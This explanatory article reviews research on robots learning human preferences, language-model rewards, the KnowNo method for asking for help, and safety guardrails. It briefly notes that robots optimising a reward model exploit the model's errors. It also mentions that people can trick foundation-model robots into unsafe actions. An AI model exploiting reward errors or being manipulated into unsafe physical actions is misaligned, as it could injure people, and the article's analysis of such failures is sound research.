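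The researchers also found a way to use a poor demonstration. The robot offers it alongside two new trajectories, then carries the person's favourite of the three into the next round to compare with new ones. On the driving task with a poor demonstration, far more than 25 ordinary queries were needed to match ten of these. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), the journal version of this research, adds information gain, which reduced wrong answers most in the early queries.

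Fifteen people then trained a real Fetch robot to reach a goal while avoiding a block. Each used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations and one that used a single demonstration and 15 preference queries. They significantly preferred the second system and thought the robot did the task better with it (p = 0.02 for both). They did not find it significantly easier to use, and several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each query.

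Many of the robots that learned only from demonstrations never tried to reach the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning had produced a reward function that explained the demonstrations well but gave too much weight to avoiding the block. This did no harm during training because the block was far enough away. In one of the tests the block was closer, and staying put scored better than reaching past it. The robots that also used preference queries had much less of this trouble, though Palan and colleagues leave a rigorous test of the difference to later work.

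Preference data can mislead in the same way. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which Sadigh co-wrote with Stephen Casper and many others, notes that a reward model can generalise badly even when every human label is correct. A robot that optimises the reward model will tend to find the situations where the model is wrong. More answers help only if they cover those situations, which 15 queries about a distant block do not.

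According to the same paper, a fundamental problem is that one reward function cannot represent a diverse society. Even the ten people in Bıyık and Sadigh's study disagreed. In their second task, a robot tossed a ball towards two baskets, and three people preferred the red basket while most of the others preferred the green one. A robot that averaged their weights might satisfy nobody. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) instead learns several reward functions by asking people to rank sets of trajectories. It chooses the sets using information gain, because volume removal favours trajectories so similar that people can't rank them reliably.

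Combining different people's demonstrations can also make a robot perform worse. In an example from Sadigh's slides, a robot that learned from one student's demonstrations succeeded 14% of the time, but only 7% after the researchers added a second student's demonstrations. Two people may do the same task in different but equally sensible ways, and a robot that imitates both can fail to follow either one. Kanishk Gandhi, Siddharth Karamcheti and others in Sadigh's group measured how well each new demonstration fits the existing ones. They used this measure to filter out incompatible demonstrations and to show people, during a demonstration, whether their actions were compatible.

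### Judging by regret

All these methods assume that people compare trajectories by adding up rewards. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), which Sadigh co-wrote, argues that this model is wrong. Suppose a robot gets a reward only when it reaches a goal. One clip shows it moving towards the goal and another shows it moving away, but it doesn't reach the goal in either. Both clips have a total reward of zero, so the usual model predicts that people will be indifferent, though they would presumably prefer the first.

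Hejna and colleagues assume instead that people judge by regret, meaning how much worse the robot's actions were than the best ones available. In the example, moving away causes more regret. They then use a result from a branch of reinforcement learning that rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied:

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

A* is the negative of the regret from taking action a in state s, π* is the best policy, and α sets how varied its choices are. The best policy rarely takes actions that would cause much regret, so its probabilities already contain everything the preference model needs. There is no need to learn a reward function first and then search for a policy that maximises it. For a preferred clip (+) and a rejected clip (−), the loss is

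loss = −log [ exp(S⁺) / (exp(S⁺) + exp(S⁻)) ], with S = Σ γᵗ α log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where γ gives less weight to later steps. To see how it works, take α and γ as 1. If the current policy gives the two actions in the preferred clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, their product is 0.20. If it gives those in the rejected clip 0.25 and 0.2, the product is 0.05. The policy then implies an 80% chance that the person prefers the first clip, and the loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22. Training reduces the loss by making the preferred actions more likely relative to the rejected ones. This is ordinary supervised learning, with no trial and error.

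Hejna and colleagues tested the method on MetaWorld, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, using policies that took camera images as input. The method matched approaches that use reinforcement learning while running 1.6 times faster and using a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per clip, it beat them on five of six tasks.

This removes a demanding step, but the method still depends on a model of how people answer. The proof that it finds the best policy assumes unlimited comparisons from people who judge by regret. Judging by regret seems hard for a novice, who may not know what the best action would have been. With limited data, many policies can fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions found nowhere in the data. Hejna and colleagues therefore add a term to discourage such policies. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*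 (2025) builds on their approach and repeats both of their criticisms of the older one, that rewards alone don't explain preferences and that reinforcement learning is hard to do well.

### Four queries for a walking robot

Even with well-chosen queries, learning from comparisons alone can take hundreds of answers, too many for a simple request such as making a robot dog look happy. Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, start with a description of the desired behaviour in words. The language model GPT-4 turns it into several candidate gaits, each described by five numbers: a speed, a body angle and a choice among three stepping patterns. The robot performs the candidates and the user ranks them. The program then finds the five numbers that best fit the ranking. The robot already has a policy that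 can follow any such set of numbers, so it can change its gait without further training.

As few as four candidates were enough. In simulation, the researchers chose a target gait for each of five moods, such as "sad" or "excited", and measured how close each method came to it. The average squared error was 0.223 for the combined method, 0.455 for preference learning with random candidates and 0.821 for the language model alone. In the user studies, people preferred the combined method's gaits 76% of the time.

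Part of this efficiency comes from a strong assumption. Four ranked gaits provide only six comparisons, so the program cuts each performance into short overlapping pieces and assumes that every piece of a better performance is better than every piece of a worse one. That is reasonable for a steady trot but not for a robot that walks well and then stumbles. The limits of hand-chosen features are also extreme here, because a user who wants the robot to wag its body from side to side has no number to describe that movement.

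### Students and software

Much of this research spread through Sadigh's students. Bıyık, who led several of the papers, brought the methods together in his dissertation, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), and now runs a laboratory at the University of Southern California. Sadigh's slides also include work that fits the gait of an exoskeleton, a wearable robot, to its user's preferences. That work drops the assumption that the reward is a simple weighted sum.

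The group's software library, *APReL* (2021), lets other researchers use these methods. It includes volume removal, information gain, batch selection and the option of starting from demonstrations, along with alternative ways of choosing queries. Researchers can compare them on the same task in any simulator that follows a common standard.

Chatbot developers also train their models on human comparisons, but that practice comes from a separate line of work. Paul Christiano and colleagues published a method for learning from comparisons with deep neural networks in 2017, the same year as Sadigh's paper. Their networks did not need hand-chosen features, but Bıyık and Sadigh note that deep reinforcement learning can require more queries.

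## Language models in robots: rewards, plans and asking for help

Most of the preference methods above need a researcher to choose the features first, and some wishes are hard to turn into features. A user may know what they mean by a "versatile" negotiating agent but be unable to write a formula for it. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) proposed that the user describe the behaviour in words, or give a few examples, and that a language model judge whether the agent's behaviour matches.

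### A language model as the judge

The prompt has four parts: a description of the task, the user's wishes, a text version of what the agent just did, and a question about whether the agent's behavior fits those wishes. The answer, yes or no, becomes a reward of 1 or 0, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent on it. The user describes their wishes once, before training starts. The language model that answered the question was a version of GPT-3, which is several generations out of date, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

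The researchers used three kinds of games and no robots. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes a split of some money and the other accepts or rejects it. The agent had to learn which splits its user would reject, such as any that gave the user less than 30%. In matrix games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompt named a goal, such as equal rewards for both players, and gave no examples. In the third game, two agents bargained over books, hats and balls, and the user wanted a particular style of negotiating.

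The baseline for the first and third games was a small model trained on the same examples. For the matrix games, it was the same language model without the user's goal.

| Game | Correct rewards, comparison | Correct rewards, language model | Agent's accuracy, comparison | Agent's accuracy, language model | Agent's accuracy, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 67% | 91% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
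| Matrix games | 19% | 61% | 54% | 88% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 50% | 90% | 33% | 80% | 84% |

In the matrix games, the agents did better than their judge because an agent had to find only one good outcome, while the judge got no credit if it included a single wrong one. In the Ultimatum Game, the language model had little advantage over the small model when both got ten examples. Its advantage came from a single example with a short explanation, which the small model could not read. Without the explanation, the accuracy of the language model's rewards fell by about 32 points.

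Ten people also chose negotiating styles, including "polite" and "ambitious", and labelled three examples each. They rated the resulting agents 3.72 out of 5 on average for matching the style, against 1.56 for agents trained on the opposite labels (p < 0.001). Agents trained on opposite labels are a weak baseline, so the result shows that the labels steered the agent, but not that this works better than other ways of learning what those people wanted. Kwon and colleagues call it a pilot study and list the yes-or-no reward as a limitation.

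### When a robot should ask

Language models can also plan a robot's next step. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. A robot that always takes the option the model scores highest may pick the metal bowl and start a fire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for deciding when the robot should check with a person first.

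The language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which of the five is right, and the probability it gives to each option's letter is that option's score. The method scores letters instead of whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

These scores can't be taken at face value, since language models are often confident and wrong. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers containing the right one at a chosen rate. The researchers collect N example scenarios, label the correct option in each, and compute

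κ = 1 − (score of the correct option)

They sort these values from smallest to largest and take the value q at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where ε is the failure rate they will tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q.

With 400 examples and ε = 0.15, the position is 341, so 341 of the 400 correct options would have passed the threshold. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the examples, its κ is equally likely to fall at any position in the ranking. The correct option therefore has at least a 341/401 chance of passing, or about 85%.

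Here is a made-up case with four options and a threshold of 0.20:

| Option | Score for "place the bowl in the microwave" | Score for "place the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Metal bowl in the microwave | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Plastic bowl in the sink | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| An option not listed here | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Options that pass** | 2 | 1 |
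| **What the robot does** | Asks which bowl | Acts |

A more obvious rule is to add options from the highest score down until their scores total at least 85%. The first two reach only 83%, so the robot would also ask the person about the sink. This rule also has no guarantee, because it treats the model's scores as real probabilities.

### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo guarantees that the robot will complete at least a chosen share of new tasks, counting those where it asked for help. The calibration examples might be an unlucky sample, so Ren and colleagues set the threshold more cautiously, to be 99% sure that the guarantee holds for the examples they drew. With 400 examples, they have to aim for a success rate of about 89% to guarantee 85%.

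The guarantee holds even if the language model is poor. When the researchers replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards particular letters, the plans still met the target, but the robot would have needed help 86% of the time instead of 67%. Only the claim that the robot offers people as few options as possible depends on accurate scores.

It does require that new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration examples and that the person answer correctly when asked. The text given to the model must also describe the objects accurately, and the robot must be able to carry out the step it chooses.

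The guarantee is also an average over tasks. If one task in ten involved a metal bowl, the robot could get all of those wrong without asking and still meet an 85% target. A fire would count the same as a misplaced block. For a home robot, this seems a more serious limitation than the technical assumptions, because the dangerous cases are likely to be rare.

Errors compound in tasks with several steps. If three independent steps were each correct 75% of the time, all three would be correct only 42% of the time. In practice, the steps aren't independent either, since each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences and give each one the lowest score that the correct option received at any step. That score passes the threshold exactly when every step passes, so the robot can check one step at a time and the guarantee still covers the whole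 task.

They tested this on a robot arm that sorted three items of toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model knew. A second robot, in an office kitchen, received instructions that were ambiguous or potentially unsafe. "Simple Set" is the rule that adds up the scores, and they tuned it to produce as many correct plans as KnowNo.

| Test | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Asked for help |
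|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The plans met both targets, but in the kitchen the robot completed only 76% of tasks, because the guarantee doesn't cover failed grasps. Asking for help clearly works, and KnowNo needs less of it than the simpler rule. But it still asked for help in 92% of the sorting trials and failed about a quarter of them. The food preferences came from a simulated person, and the experiments assumed faithful answers, so they don't show how often real people would answer wrongly or lose patience.

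The KnowNo paper won the best student paper award at the 2023 Conference on Robot Learning. Its first and last authors were at Princeton, and Sadigh was one of 14 authors. The paper lists her affiliation as Google DeepMind, which confirms that she had a role there in 2023 but not that she still does. Ren and colleagues suggest combining KnowNo with active preference queries, so the robot could ask more open-ended questions about what a person wants.

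Vocal Sandbox, a system from Sadigh's group, asks for approval every time before it moves. Stanford HAI's *Making Robots Real Partners in Daily Life* (2024) describes how it worked with a person packing gift bags. If the robot doesn't know what a toy car is, it asks, and the person clicks on the car in a camera image. The person can also explain that to "pack" something means to pick it up, go to the bag and let go. The robot then displays each step and the path its arm will take, and waits for an "OK". This method needs no calibration examples, but it takes some of the person's attention every time and protects them only if they check the plan.

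### Assistive arms and general-purpose policies

Someone with a disability may have to steer a robot arm with many joints using a joystick that moves in only two directions. With learned latent actions, a neural network learns from demonstrations how to translate the joystick's movements into useful movements of the whole arm. Sadigh has described combining this with language instructions, so that the person and the robot share control. *"No, to the Right"* (2023), led by Yuchen Cui and Siddharth Karamcheti, describes a way for people to correct a robot in words while it is moving. Sadigh's group has also worked on robots that feed people, with separate papers on skewering food, scooping it and placing it in the mouth, where the robot has to balance efficiency against comfort. Jennifer Grannen, a student who worked on feeding and Vocal Sandbox, hopes users will be able to teach such a robot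 new foods and commands like "feed me the soup".

Sadigh has also contributed to vision-language-action models, neural networks that take images and an instruction and output robot movements. OpenVLA (2024) is an open-source model that adapts a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model to control robots. RT-H (2024) first describes a movement in words, such as "move arm forward", and then generates the motor commands, so a person can correct the words instead of taking over the arm. Stanford ILIAD lists 18 authors for OpenVLA and nine for RT-H.

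Two other joint papers used language models in less expected ways. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023) found that the models can extend and transform patterns even when arbitrary symbols replace the usual ones. In *Interactive Learning and Control in the Era of Large Models*, Sadigh says there is "some evidence" that this helps with control problems. *Generative Expressive Robot Behaviors using Large Language Models* (2024) used language models to produce movements that people can read as social signals, such as a nod.

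### How general the new robots are

Developers of general-purpose robot policies usually choose their own tests, which makes it hard to tell how general the policies are. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) start from a task the robot can do, such as "put carrot on plate", and change one thing at a time. A change can affect what the robot sees, what the instruction says, how the robot has to move, or a combination of these. For example, asking for "the orange object" instead of the carrot changes only the instruction, while moving the carrot changes both what the robot sees and how it has to move.

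They identified 22 kinds of change and tested 14 of them in more than 1,600 trials on real robots. Open-source vision-language-action models often performed poorly when the instruction changed, even though they had been trained on huge amounts of internet text. This matters for safety as well as convenience, because a policy that recognizes "carrot" but not "the orange object" may also fail to recognize a warning in unfamiliar words.

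One response is to train on data from the places where robots work. In *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels*, Grannen, Pan and colleagues (2025) sent a robot called Scanford to photograph shelves for two weeks in Stanford's East Asia Library, where a full inventory takes five librarians about nine months. A vision-language model read the titles and call numbers, and the program compared its output with the library's catalogue. The program kept only the images where the titles matched and the books were in the right order, then used them to retrain the model.

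After 2,103 shelves, the model identified 71.8% of books correctly, up from 32.0%. It also improved at reading other text, from 24.8% to 46.6% in English and from 30.8% to 38.0% in Chinese. The librarians estimated that the robot had saved 18.7 hours of work.

The catalogue made this possible by providing an answer key that nobody had to write. Robots that fold laundry or feed people have no such key. The filter also discards images that the model reads badly, which are probably the ones it most needs to learn from. The gains are still large, and the improvement on text from outside the library suggests that the model learned more than the book titles.

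### Stronger models as guides

Reasoning models have improved a lot since KnowNo, and other groups are now using them to supervise robot policies. *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated robot arm with a constant error in all its movements. The policy alone succeeded in 9% of episodes. The policy succeeded in 87% when Claude Opus 5.5 watched and sent advice such as "push right, slightly", which the researchers had trained the policy to follow. GPT-6 Astra, controlling the arm by itself, succeeded in 78%, but its successes took a median of 2.1 minutes instead of 55 seconds.

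The system also recovered from misheard or changed requests in 91% to 100% of episodes by reversing the robot's movements and starting again with a corrected instruction. However, the reasoning model already had the user's intended request. In KnowNo's experiments, the instruction was unclear, and better reasoning can't always determine which bowl someone meant.

Coding agents can also write the robot's program and repair it after it fails. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared models on five simulated tasks, including hanging up a tool and plugging in a cable. After two rounds of feedback, the best setting of Claude Opus 5 improved from 41% to 81%, about the same as a human-written program (82%). GPT-6 Astra improved only from 43% to 48%.

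The models differed mostly in how well they diagnosed failures. In the tool-hanging task, an agent that received one report per attempt succeeded 7% of the time. It kept repairing the final reach, although the mistake was in an earlier estimate of where the wrench's ring was. With a report on each step of the program, the success rate rose to 90%. Neither study used a physical robot, so how well these gains carry over to one is still unknown.

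### Her views on foundation models

A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The term comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report with more than a hundred authors, including Sadigh. Her slides for a 2023 panel at a control conference, *Foundation Models for Robotics*, begin with the case against using these models. The objections are that controlling a robot is much harder than predicting the next word, that earlier methods of this kind succeeded only 40% to 50% of the time on simple tasks, and that a continuous world might require infinite data. Another is that engineers already knew how to plan tasks, so a language model that plans may not address the real bottleneck.

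Sadigh wants to give foundation models a chance anyway. She asks what it would take for robotics to change as language processing did, when training once on a large amount of data gave good results on many tasks. She also sees uses for existing models in learning what people want. At a Stanford robotics conference she co-organised in 2025, she said better hardware had made it realistic to apply these advances to physical robots (Stanford HAI, 2025). Another speaker, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, was more cautious. He expected it to take at least a decade of steady improvement to get from laboratory demonstrations to reliable, affordable robots.

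One of her slides on whether to curate robot data reads "Dorsa thinks yes, but not everyone agrees". The slide gives no reason, but one possible reason is that extra data can hurt performance, as with the robot that got worse after learning from a second student. Data selection was crucial to progress in vision and language, according to the summary of ReMix, her group's 2024 method for choosing the mixture of training data.

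Sadigh's slides list only bias under what to be careful about. She asks what the equivalent of GPT-3's bias would be in a robotics foundation model, but doesn't answer. At the 2025 conference, the historian Londa Schiebinger gave a possible example when she asked whether patients would comply more with a robot nurse designed to look female. Neither Sadigh's slides nor the abstracts of her talks mention catastrophic AI risk or regulation. She uses "aligned" there to describe agents that do what their users want.

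### Safety outside the model

Other researchers argue that a robot run by a foundation model needs safety mechanisms that are separate from the model. *The case for physical AI safety*, an essay on LessWrong, notes that such robots typically succeed in around 80% to 90% of trials on controlled benchmarks. Some of the failures could injure someone. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, add that people can trick these robots into unsafe actions, and call for several layers of protection that take context into account.

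In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that robots need more than one safety layer. A filter that prevents collisions can't detect when handing someone a knife is dangerous. A language model might recognise that danger but react too slowly to prevent a collision. The researchers propose one layer that monitors the robot's perception, plans and movements, and another that can reject a plan or override a motor command.

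Kim and colleagues class KnowNo among the methods that check decisions, which can't guarantee physical safety while the robot is moving. This seems right, and the kitchen results show that a robot can have a correct plan and still fail to complete the task. But separate layers also have problems. Somebody still has to specify what counts as unsafe, which was already difficult for formal verification, and a cautious filter can stop a robot from doing anything useful. As a direction for research, Kim and colleagues suggest designing the layers together so that each can be less conservative.
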